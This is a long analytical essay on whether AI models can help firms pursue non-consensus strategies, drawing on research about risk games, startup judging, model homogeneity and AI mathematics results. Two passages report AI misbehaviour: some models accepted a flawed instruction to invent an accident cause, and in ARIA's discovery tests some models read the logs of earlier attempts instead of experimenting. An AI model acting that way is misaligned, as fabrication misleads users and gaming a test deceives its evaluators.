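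The benchmark for this game was the strategy with the highest expected score, staking 95 percent every time. Consider a player who starts with 100 points and makes five bets, each with a 60 percent chance of winning. If the player wins three and loses two, staking 95 percent leaves about 2 points, while staking 25 percent leaves about 110. The bold strategy has the higher average, about 239 points against 128, only because a rare run of five wins yields more than 2,800. Li and colleagues note that this strategy lacks the adjustment to risk that healthy people normally make. Calling these models "near-optimal" therefore depends on using the average score as the standard, and a company that can go bankrupt might well choose a different one.

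The differences between models matter for the same reason. Given identical instructions, they ranged from very cautious to very bold, so a board that asks a model for advice may get an attitude to risk that the board never chose. Prompting may not easily change that attitude. When the researchers told GPT-4o to play a risk-taking or a risk-averse person, its general pattern of choices stayed the same.

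In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players matched cards by colour, shape or number and worked out the rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect". After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changed without warning. Four of the models did better than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as people. The four models' mistakes more often came from still following the old rule, whereas people made more random errors.

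These games capture only part of what makes strategy uncertain. The decks start with unknown odds, but 80 rounds of quick feedback largely reveal them. A company choosing its direction for the next decade may get only one chance. The players also know every option, nothing unlisted can happen, and a single score defines success, so no values conflict. Li and colleagues suspect that models would struggle with the productive irrationality that led the Wright brothers to continue test flights despite frequent crashes. However, a test flight is an experiment, which the expected-value rule can justify. Lakhani uses the same brothers to make the opposite point, that their breakthrough built on 30 years of earlier work on flight.

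### Experiments with unclear briefs

For a more recent experiment, reported in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios, ten of them strategic, and put three kinds of ambiguity into each. They used the word broadly to include missing context, vague terms, contradictions and unclear wording. In one scenario, a company has built an AI companion, and users are becoming emotionally attached to it. Its constitution forbids features that create dependency, a new investor wants as many people as possible to use the product daily, the outcome of a coming safety summit is unknown, and the product must achieve "broad market adoption".

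The researchers first asked four models to name the three kinds of ambiguity in each scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.6 percent right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2, GPT-5.1 87.8 and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3. Random guessing would score 75 percent because there were only four kinds to choose from, which makes these scores less impressive. The models also had definitions and examples of each kind, which a manager facing a new problem does not have.

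Three management academics then answered questions that Gemini had written about the ambiguities, and Gemini made a decision with none, two or all three of the ambiguities resolved. Claude graded the decisions from 1 to 5. The average score for respecting the constraints in the brief rose from 3.15 with no answers to 4.53 with all three. The reasoning also improved, but the score for how practical the plan looked hardly changed, so a manager could not have used that impression to tell whether a plan rested on facts or guesses. The grades are uncertain. When 16 practising managers rated a sample of decisions, their scores had an average correlation with one another of only 0.16. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the managers' combined average, but averaging removes much of the individual disagreement, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

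In the AI companion case, the experts answered that users' health came before the investor's demand, which settled the conflict of values. They also told the model that the summit would lead to strict limits on addictive design, which a real manager could not have known. Gemini recommended limits and warnings to protect users both before and after it had this information. The higher scores therefore measure how much a model benefits when someone else resolves the uncertainty, and are little evidence of how well it chooses when nobody can.

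The last part of the study tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. The researchers gave each model three flawed instructions. One defined broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Another required the firm to move half its bottle customers to tubes without selling fewer bottles. The last told the model to invent a cause for an accident to meet a customer's deadline. Claude objected to all three, while DeepSeek accepted them all. GPT-5.1 and Gemini accepted the low adoption target but refused to invent a cause. Gemini also objected to the bottle instruction, while GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem and then tried to comply.

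The test is small, with one scenario for each kind of flaw. It also contained only bad premises, so a model that objected to everything unusual would have got full marks. A founder with a non-consensus plan needs an adviser that can tell an impossible sales target from an unpopular belief about customers who do not exist yet, and the test did not measure that ability.

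## Being right where others disagree

A company gains little from being right about a strategy when everyone else agrees, because the prices of what it needs to buy already reflect that shared expectation. In many other kinds of work, following expert opinion is a good way to be right, and it doesn't matter that others do the same. A doctor who prescribes the standard antibiotic will usually cure the patient, even if other doctors prescribe it too. Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, applied the point about prices to the markets where firms acquire the resources for a strategy, such as patents, land or other companies. If everyone correctly expects what a resource will earn, its price will roughly equal those earnings. The buyer then makes only a normal return, even if the strategy succeeds and the firm dominates its market.

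Suppose a patent will be worth 100 if a new technology succeeds and nothing if it fails. Most informed people put the chance of success at 0.1, so the patent sells for 10. If the true chance is 0.3, the patent is worth 30 on average, and a buyer who knows this gains an average of 20. Once everyone believes 0.3, the price rises to 30 and new buyers can expect no gain, although the technology is as promising as before.

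Dissent can also lose money. Take a project that returns 100 if it succeeds but has only a 0.05 chance of success. Someone who believes the chance is 0.3 and pays 10 for the project loses 5 on average. If two such enthusiasts bid the price up to 25, the winner loses 20 on average. Barney argues that unusual profits depend on having different expectations from other firms, and that a firm whose expectations paid off may have been well informed or just lucky.

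Some resources have no price, such as a reputation for quality, which a firm has to build over years. Where prices do exist, they may reflect only the uses people have thought of. *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity* defines an opportunity as a case where prices fail to reflect the value of a resource's best use. For example, the wages of Taiwan's chip engineers in 1986 could hardly have reflected their value to a foundry industry that almost nobody expected.

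### Why average accuracy misleads

A board choosing an AI adviser might ask how often the adviser's forecasts are right. Suppose a model and the consensus each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a product will reach its sales target. They agree on 900 and are right on 720 of those. On each of the other 100, only one of them is right. If the model is right on 40 of these disputed questions, it scores 76 percent overall and the consensus scores 78. If the model is right on 60, the scores are reversed.

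The two models' overall scores hardly differ. But if a firm bet on a model's prediction at even odds whenever the model disagreed with the consensus, the firm would win 40 bets and lose 60 with the weaker model, and win 60 and lose 40 with the stronger one. A model that copied the consensus would score about as well as either, but would never give the firm a reason to bet.

Yes-or-no scoring can also hide valuable disagreements. Someone who gives the patent a 0.3 chance and someone who gives it 0.1 both expect it to fail, so their answers would count as agreement. When the possible gain is large, a dissenter can be wrong most of the time and still profit. A buyer who pays 10 for each chance of winning 100 makes money if they win more than one time in ten.

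This suggests a reply to the objection that AI only repeats what most people think. A user can ask a model for its probability without showing it the market price, then look only at the cases where the two differ widely. The model can be useful here even if it is less accurate than the market. Suppose that in past cases where its estimate was 0.3 and the price implied 0.1, the projects succeeded 15 percent of the time. The market's estimate was closer, but a project that paid 100 if it succeeded would have cost 10 and been worth 15 on average.

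The method requires a record of what people believed and enough past disagreements to tell skill from luck. A trading firm may have thousands of them, while a company that changes direction once a decade has hardly any. It would learn little even from ten 50-50 calls, since someone tossing a coin gets at least six out of ten right 38 percent of the time.

### Whether AI drifts towards the consensus

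In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Teppo Felin claims that AI only looks backward. He also gives a separate, general reason to expect it to produce majority views. Training rewards a model for its average performance, so it mostly learns patterns that recur. Felin calls the drawback "population loss", because what works best on average may be wrong for a particular decision. He adds that recurring patterns are largely the ones people agree on, whereas he expects new value to come from disagreement.

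However, a model that learns from a population can still give answers that differ from the average. A weather model trained on thousands of past days can forecast an extreme storm if the pressure readings point to one. Similarly, a language model's advice can change when the prompt describes a firm's patents, debts and customers. How well this works depends on whether the training data show how such details affect results. The data may show very little about a firm unlike any other, and such firms are probably the most likely to have a non-consensus plan.

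A model may also be able to produce an unusual idea but seldom do so. If the idea has a 2 percent chance of being its answer, a user who asks once will almost certainly get a more common one. In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time. It reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper also converted answers to many other prompts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair on a scale where unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. Answers that one model gave to the same prompt typically averaged above 0.8. If companies asking for a strategy got answers this similar, many of them would end up bidding for the same resources.

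*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a re-test in which newer models' answers were no more varied. The researchers asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. About 80 percent of the answers about time mentioned a river, but the rest did not form a second cluster. Only 14 percent mentioned a weaver, and others compared time to a pickpocket, a fire or a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied topics, so the original example made models look more uniform than they usually are.

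Schaeffer and colleagues' main criticism is that the original study, by Jiang and colleagues, compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer's team instead looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

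Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The re-test also examined whether users can get more variety by asking for it. The researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. The answers became more varied by the numerical measures, and the most common idea's share of the answers that a model could classify fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and the researchers did not test whether the answers were any good. A company would need to know that, because unusual plans are useful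 only if someone can pick out a good one, and a model told to disagree with the majority will do so even when the majority is right.

Models seem to favour popular answers in business advice too. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona and summarised in Harvard Business Review. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model had to choose between two courses of action, such as pursuing long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to help them. The models usually clustered on the same option, though the researchers had expected the choices to vary with the details of each case. The models also tended to favour ideas with fashionable associations, such as "augmentation". Rewording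 the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference.

Clustering alone doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since one option might suit most of the firms. It would be a serious fault, though, if a model still recommended long-term growth to a firm with three months of cash left. People follow fashion too, and the researchers compared the models to a new business graduate or junior consultant repeating what is popular. Developers have since released stronger models, which may take more account of the details. But the models in the metaphor re-test were as repetitive as older ones, so there is little reason to assume that variety will improve just because models become more capable.

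### When competitors use the same tool

An adviser that is right when others are wrong becomes less valuable as rivals start to use it. In the patent example, if one firm's AI correctly puts the chance of success at 0.3, the firm gains 20. If every bidder's AI gives the same estimate, the price rises to 30 and the seller gets the gain. Barney, in later work with Reeves, makes this kind of objection to AI, as do Wingate and co-authors. They argue that a tool every firm can buy becomes a cost of doing business and cannot give any of them a lasting advantage. Something similar may already be happening in venture capital. Bissoto (2024) reports a recent decline in predictability there and suggests that investors' own use of machine learning may have contributed.

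In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Felipe Csaszar replies by comparing AI with the internet of 1995. Access was becoming widespread, but only a few firms, such as Amazon and Google, used the internet to build lasting advantages. He says they understood its potential better than others and then protected their lead through scale, network effects and data that rivals lacked. Karim Lakhani similarly expects the advantage to go to firms that learn to use AI faster and more skilfully than their competitors.

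The comparison shows that a widely available tool can support unusual businesses. But in 1995, people foresaw what the internet made possible. If a widely available AI had provided that foresight, every firm could have learned of the same opportunity at once, and the early advantage would have been much smaller. Amazon and Google are also famous because they won, while many other firms with bold ideas about the internet failed.

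A firm can get different advice from the same tool more directly by giving it private information. Barney argued in 1986 that a firm can form better expectations than its rivals by analysing its own skills and capabilities, but cannot expect to do so by analysing the competitive environment. Two battery makers that give the same model the same market reports will probably get similar forecasts. If one of them adds the results of its failed prototypes and its notes from customer visits, its forecast may differ from its rival's for a good reason. The AI then helps the firm disagree with the market, but the advantage depends on information that someone had to decide to collect.

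### Evidence from investors and scientists

Venture capitalists have used machine learning to screen startups for years, so their record offers some evidence of how machines affect the search for unusual companies. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli studied firms that had adopted such tools. To measure how closely each startup resembled what investors had already tried, he compared its business description with those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry. Firms that adopted the tools shifted their money towards familiar businesses. They became better at avoiding failures among these businesses, but less likely to back the rare big successes. In an interview for HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli describes these successes as startups that go public or obtain highly cited patents.

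Firms that adopt AI may have preferred familiar businesses anyway, so Bonelli looked for an outside event that pushed some of them to adopt it. Amazon's cloud computing service had made it cheaper to start software and web companies, so investors in those industries had many more startups to assess and a reason to automate their screening. Bonelli uses this event to argue that the technology itself changed what they funded. His argument assumes that the increase in startups did not change their choices in other ways, but an overworked investor without any software might also fall back on familiar ideas. The result also may not apply to current language models, which can read a business plan and reason about it. The tools Bonelli studied extrapolated from quantitative patterns in the records of past startups.

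Human investors are also biased. *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (Chicago Booth Review, 2022) reports Diag Davenport's argument that venture capitalists pay too much attention to founders' backgrounds. He estimated that they could earn 10 percent more by relying less on their impressions and more on data. This is some evidence that a model can profitably disagree with experts. It is compatible with Bonelli's result, since an investor can raise the average return by avoiding weak startups while becoming worse at finding exceptional ones.

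Data can also widen an investor's search. According to an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, investors used to depend on referrals, but data tools let them track thousands of startups through signs such as hiring and website traffic. There is some evidence that investors who adopt these tools back more startups outside the traditional venture hubs, and that these startups are more likely to achieve major success than those in the hubs. This need not contradict Bonelli either, because a startup in an overlooked city may still have a familiar business.

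In science, AI seems to benefit individual researchers while research as a whole becomes narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, including James Evans from the strategy debate, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. The team used a language model to identify about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

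To measure breadth, the researchers placed papers in a space where those on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how much of that space batches of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them were building on each other's work. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful. A topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

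The narrowing is small, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of the papers used methods older than language models, although early data on newer systems look similar. Still, the incentives resemble those in business. A scientist can do well by choosing a question that suits AI, even if many others choose it too and neglect questions with little data. A company that chose data-rich markets because AI works well there would probably find its competitors there too.

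### Disagreement as a sign of value

If valuable ideas tend to divide opinion, disagreement among experts might help identify them. Gius (2025) tested this in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, using data on 2,650 startups in 67 competitions. At least three judges graded each startup separately from 1 to 7. The judges included investors, former founders and other experts. Gius measured disagreement by the standard deviation of each startup's scores, which shows how widely they spread around the average. Differences between judges of the same startup accounted for 62 percent of the variation in scores.

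Among startups with the same average grade, those that divided the judges tended to do better later. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, a draft paper by Gius (2024), linked a 20 percent increase in disagreement to about a third more later funding, a 2.5 percent higher likelihood of at least a million dollars in yearly revenue, and a 2 percent higher probability of a stock-market listing or sale. The last figure relies partly on forecasts by the data company PitchBook. The divisive startups were no more likely to close, so disagreement wasn't simply a sign of risk.

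The effect depended on how distinctive the startup was. Among the half whose descriptions most resembled other entries, disagreement still predicted funding, but not revenue or the chance of a listing or sale. Gius suggests this is because many venture firms invest whenever one partner is enthusiastic, which would favour any startup that divides opinion, whether or not the idea is good. Some disagreement also comes from confusion. When startups reached a later round, often with clearer application materials, the judges' disagreement about them fell by about 20 percent.

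In this research, the judges' average grade strongly predicted a startup's success, though partly because the winners received money and recognition. Agreement among experts was therefore informative, and their disagreement added further information. Felin overstates the result by citing it as evidence that disagreement is the best predictor of success.

The finding also weakens Felin's claim that systems trained on populations are poorly equipped to recognise this kind of signal. Gius found the signal as a statistical pattern across a population of past startups, and a machine could learn it the same way. But a system trained only to predict the average score would miss it. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues ask whether an AI judge should imitate the experts' consensus or model each expert separately. A system that models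 each expert could show a board which plans were likely to divide its experts, but the board would have to find out why.

Gius's measure would not help with a plan that every expert rejects, and neither would a machine that used it. Because the experts agree, the plan gets the same low disagreement score as an ordinary bad idea. Gius accepts this limit and says investors cannot tell extremely contrarian ideas from flawed ones. A founder with such a plan can't cite anyone's opinion in its favour and has to explain why it would work.

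## Whether a system trained on the past can form a new theory

An explanation of why an unpopular plan would work is a kind of theory. It connects causes to effects, so it also tells a founder what to try first. Teppo Felin's case against AI strategists rests largely on the claim that a language model cannot come up with one. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, make that case at length, and their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

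1. A language model learns only from what people wrote in the past.
2. Its beliefs follow whatever those texts most often support.
3. New knowledge and new value often begin with a belief that the available evidence does not yet support.
4. Such a belief becomes productive when its holder also has a theory of cause and effect, which shows what experiment to run.
5. Therefore, a language model cannot originate knowledge or value of this kind, except by a fluke.

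Felin and Holweg call a gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry". Psychologists usually study such gaps as faults, as when someone clings to a conspiracy theory. Felin and Holweg are interested in beliefs that look just as unreasonable at the time but turn out to be right.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the American scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in the idea. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, Samuel Langley's machine failed, and the New York Times estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Anyone who based their beliefs on this evidence would have expected the Wrights to fail.

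The Wright brothers looked at the same evidence as LeConte but asked a different question. He had considered how much birds weighed, whereas they watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They decided that building a flying machine meant solving the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found that some of the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. They believed flight was possible before they had the evidence, and they used their theory to decide which evidence to collect.

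Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published up to that year, and consider how it would respond to Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun. Nearly all the astronomy in its training data would put the earth at the centre, so its output would describe Galileo as deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, which many educated people accepted. In their view, the model could not distinguish a belief that was ahead of its time from a false one.

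Most astronomers in 1633 could not do that either. The thought experiment compares a machine with one of the most exceptional people then alive. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the flight example because it suits their case, and that it is hard for anyone to tell early truths from delusions in advance. Many people before the Wrights believed that human flight was possible, and some died attempting it.

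### Beliefs that go against the text

As Felipe Csaszar pointed out in his reply to Felin, the first premise applies to people as well as machines. The Wrights also started from old material, including Lilienthal's records and reports of failed flights that they requested from the Smithsonian Institution. Any difference must come from the second premise, that a model favors the claims that appear most often in its training texts.

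A model asked a question without context tends to give the majority view. But training also requires it to predict the texts of dissenters. A model that predicted Copernicus would agree with Ptolemy would make errors throughout Copernicus's book, and training would correct them. It would therefore learn something of how he argued, though less thoroughly than it learned the majority view.

*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) shows how a prompt can bring out such minority views. The model Claude 3 Sonnet said no when asked whether an ordinary table is conscious. When it was told to answer as a creative scientist who develops theories of unexpected phenomena, it suggested that tables might have some rudimentary awareness. This shows that a model can express a belief that goes beyond the evidence, but not that it can pick a good one, since the same prompt would probably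 have produced a defence of astrology.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) restates the first two premises mathematically. It dates every item of training data and defines a "past information boundary", beyond which it considers a model's failure inevitable. The definition relies on the set of inputs and outputs that have a probability above zero in the training data. Taken literally, that set leaves out almost every sentence that anyone will write tomorrow, including routine ones that models write easily. The boundary therefore needs some measure of how far from the data is too far. The idea is more convincing for measurements. Nobody in 1900 could have learned the exact lift of an untested wing by reading, so the Wrights needed a wind tunnel.

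### Experiments and rewards

A model connected to laboratory equipment, software or a budget can also collect new data. The 2024 review accepts that a system must be able to act on the world to discover new things about it. But it argues that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model can learn to produce such sequences much as it learns to produce sequences of words.

The British research agency ARIA (2026) has built two tests of this ability. A model enters a simulated world with hidden rules, runs experiments and submits its account of the rules. In early runs, some models tried to read the logs of previous attempts when they could find them, which was easier than experimenting. One test counts only a model's best result from three runs in each world, so a high score would show that the model can find the rules, but not that it usually does.

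Reinforcement learning also weakens the second premise. Felin and Holweg describe training that rewards a model for resembling what people have written, but reinforcement learning fully rewards a model for writing a program that passes its tests, even if nobody has written anything like it. They were writing about the models of early 2024, and they say in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they regard as human.

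However, training can reward only what a model tries. If a model finds a certain approach once in 10,000 attempts, a million attempts will produce about 100 successes, and training will make the approach common. If the chance is one in a trillion, a million attempts will almost certainly produce no successes, and the model won't learn the approach. In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Jessica Hullman adds that developers usually keep reinforcement learning from moving a model far from what it learned from text, because the model's behaviour becomes less stable. Reinforcement learning can still move a model far from where it started if it rewards intermediate steps that the model is likely enough to try.

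James Evans describes a side effect of this training that also counts against the second premise. When developers trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to reach correct answers, the models' written reasoning began to include arguments between opposing views, though nobody had programmed this. Harder problems produced more conflict. A model that only repeated the majority view would not need such arguments.

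### Recombination

Karim Lakhani and Csaszar have another reason for thinking that learning from the past is enough. Lakhani argues that most innovation combines existing knowledge in new ways, and that AI can search the combinations much faster than people can. Csaszar compares this search with chess programs, which judge positions only roughly but make up for it by examining enormous numbers of moves.

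Felin replies that recombination does not explain why anyone tries one combination and not another. Choosing four items from a list of 1,000 known ideas gives about 41 billion possibilities, nearly all of them useless. A computer could list them quickly, but a new business may take years to judge. In Felin's account, a strategist solves this problem by using a theory to pick out the few combinations worth trying. Felin says that AI can select only by how often things have appeared together in the past.

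Game-playing programs, however, show that a machine can acquire a sense of relevance without copying it from people. A good Go program learns from the results of games which few moves to examine closely, instead of following every legal move to the end. Some of the moves it picks out are ones that strong human players would have rejected. But the program had millions of finished games to learn from, and there is no comparable set of companies with reliable explanations of why they succeeded.

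Scientists' sense of what is relevant can come from religious or mystical belief. The newsletter The Ruffian describes how a mystical belief in the central place of the sun guided Kepler's search, and how Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect that apparently separate forces were connected. A language model has been trained on accounts of many such convictions and could follow any of them, but it would need a reason to pursue one for years. The scientists' convictions were not a reliable guide. Kepler and Faraday are famous because theirs led to discoveries, and most people whose convictions led to none have been forgotten.

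Lakhani and Hullman draw different lessons from the same 2024 experiment on business ideas. Lakhani cites it as evidence that people working with AI produce more valuable ideas than crowds of people do, while Hullman cites it, along with several others, as evidence that AI's ideas are less novel. Both can be right, because a modest improvement on a familiar business may be worth more than an original idea that fails. For a non-consensus strategy, though, Hullman's finding matters more.

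### Models that have read only old texts

Researchers can now build something close to the model of 1633 by training a model from scratch on old texts alone. Several teams have done this instead of telling a modern model to pretend that it is living in the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the connection to the question is indirect. A model pretending to be in 1911 might avoid mentioning Einstein's later work and still steer a discussion of gravity towards curved space.

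A team at the University of Zurich built a family of these models called Ranke-4B. According to daily.dev, they have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data for the different versions ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Felin presents the models as a real test of his thought experiment and concludes that they can summarise the beliefs of their time but produce nothing useful about the future.

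He describes no experiment in which someone asked one of these models for a new theory. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that the Zurich team made them to reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period without hindsight, so that historians could study how people thought. A model that does this well will repeat what people believed. The models are also small. Felin and Holweg estimate that the leading models of early 2024 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, over 160 times as many as these models had.

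In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used the probabilities it assigned to words to measure how hard it was for the model to predict short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The difficulty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found a similar rise around the cutoff dates of several history models, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. These results show that the models did not predict much of the twentieth century, which the people who wrote their training texts did not foresee either.

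A test of computer programming addressed novelty more directly. Levine and his co-authors showed the model a few programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after its texts end, and asked it to write others. It succeeded only with very simple programs and small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a tiny step, but it was in a subject that did not exist in 1930. Larger versions of the model have slowly been getting better at the task.

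Later text can leak into the training data in experiments like this. Despite the team's filters, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some of its texts had the wrong date or a modern introduction. If such a model proposed a famous later discovery, researchers would first have to rule out that its training data described the discovery.

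### Deriving relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities. A history model that struggles to write more than one line of code is far from passing this test.

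In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the same theory to argue that language models cannot perform abduction, which is inventing an explanation for something puzzling. He thinks they are good at induction, which finds general rules in many examples, and increasingly good at deduction, which works out what follows from given premises.

General relativity suits his argument because very little data showed a need for it. Newton's theory of gravity matched every known observation except a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they named Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have accepted Vulcan as the explanation. Einstein was troubled instead that Newton's gravity acted instantly across empty space, which did not fit the newer physics of electric and magnetic fields. He started from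 the idea that acceleration has the same effects as gravity.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model might notice the conflict between the two kinds of physics, and could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's premises, but he denies that it could form those premises itself. If he is right, a training cutoff of 1911 is too late for the test. Einstein had his idea about acceleration in 1907 and had published it by 1911, so it would be in the model's training texts. A model that passed would mainly have shown that it can derive the theory from existing premises, which Zahavy already grants. A cutoff of 1906 would test whether it can form the premises itself.

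The deductive part was not easy for people either. By 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had found nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption and lost two years. Nearly every physicist in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test, so a machine could fail it too and still be better than most people at forming theories, including the more ordinary ones a company needs.

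### The mathematics of 2026

Felin and Holweg wrote that language models can only repackage existing knowledge. In 2026 AI systems solved a series of mathematical problems whose answers no existing text contained. One of them, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, concerns how many steps it can take to walk along the edges of a flat-sided shape from one corner to another. On a cube, which has six faces, the walk takes at most three steps. The conjecture also covers shapes in many more dimensions. The answer matters because the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as running a factory at the lowest cost, moves from corner to corner of such a shape.

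The original Hirsch conjecture was that the longest walk needed is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010 with a shape that exceeded the limit by 5 percent. That left open a weaker version, the polynomial conjecture, which allowed a larger limit as long as it followed some fixed formula built from powers, such as the number of faces squared. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written disproof, which describes a family of shapes whose longest walks eventually exceed every such formula.

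Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls leading an open online project in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, says experts disagreed about the answer and most would not have bet on it. The AI's result was therefore new, but it did not contradict a consensus.

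The Unique Games Conjecture is another problem that experts had long failed to settle. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient procedure can even slightly improve on the best approximations already known. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found much of the proof unclear and complained that it mentioned a lot of earlier work without properly discussing it. A computer had checked the proof, but Aaronson wrote that apparently no person had understood it yet.

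People had been making progress on the same problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who hurried to publish a related result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they had proved a weaker statement with a new kind of error-correcting code, and one of them had spent seven years on related questions. The AI's result was stronger, but it followed more than two decades of human groundwork in the field.

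Another result did go against what most experts believed. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. For decades, most experts thought arrangements based on square grids were essentially the best possible for large numbers of points. In May 2026, as OpenAI reported, one of its models found an infinite family of better ones. A second case may follow. In October the company said its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) calls the hypothesis a foundational assumption of computer science and reports that independent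 researchers were still examining the claim.

As in the thought experiment about Galileo, the model had read texts that mostly favoured one answer to Erdős's question, but this time it arrived at the other. It might still have repeated the majority view if someone had simply asked for its opinion. A long chain of reasoning changed the answer, and Felin and Holweg say a language model cannot reason in this way. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule.

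Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives a plausible reason why the model succeeded at Erdős's problem. Experts had mostly tried to prove him right. Those who looked for a counterexample would probably have given up on such a tedious approach without early signs of success, but the model kept going. The mathematician Will Sawin has since improved on the model's arrangement.

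### From proofs to plans

A company choosing a direction cannot check it the way a mathematician can check a proof. Huiberts accepted the Hirsch disproof without reading it because Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, had verified it. A counterexample can be even easier to check: Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* describes one that settled a famous problem in July 2026 and fitted into a single social media post. Mistakes are also found quickly. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers and corrected 14 others the day after it released them, because of an error with plus and minus signs. If a model gave a board 1,000 unpopular plans and one of them was excellent, no program could identify it.

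People had also posed all these problems and stated exactly what would count as a solution. Felin and Holweg regard formulating a problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one, and they credit the Wrights' success to the problems they chose. The two overlap, because the author of a long proof has to think of many smaller problems that nobody has posed, but those problems all serve a goal that someone else has set. Morris Chang had to find the useful question himself, which was what sort of chip company could rely on manufacturing alone. If he had put that question to a current model, the answer might well have been a foundry.

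An impractical answer is also more acceptable in mathematics than in business. According to Huiberts, the simplest shape in the Hirsch disproof has so many dimensions that writing the number down would take ten billion billion digits, and the result has little practical relevance. It still disproves the conjecture, because a single exception is enough. A business idea has to work with the money, staff and customers that the company can get.

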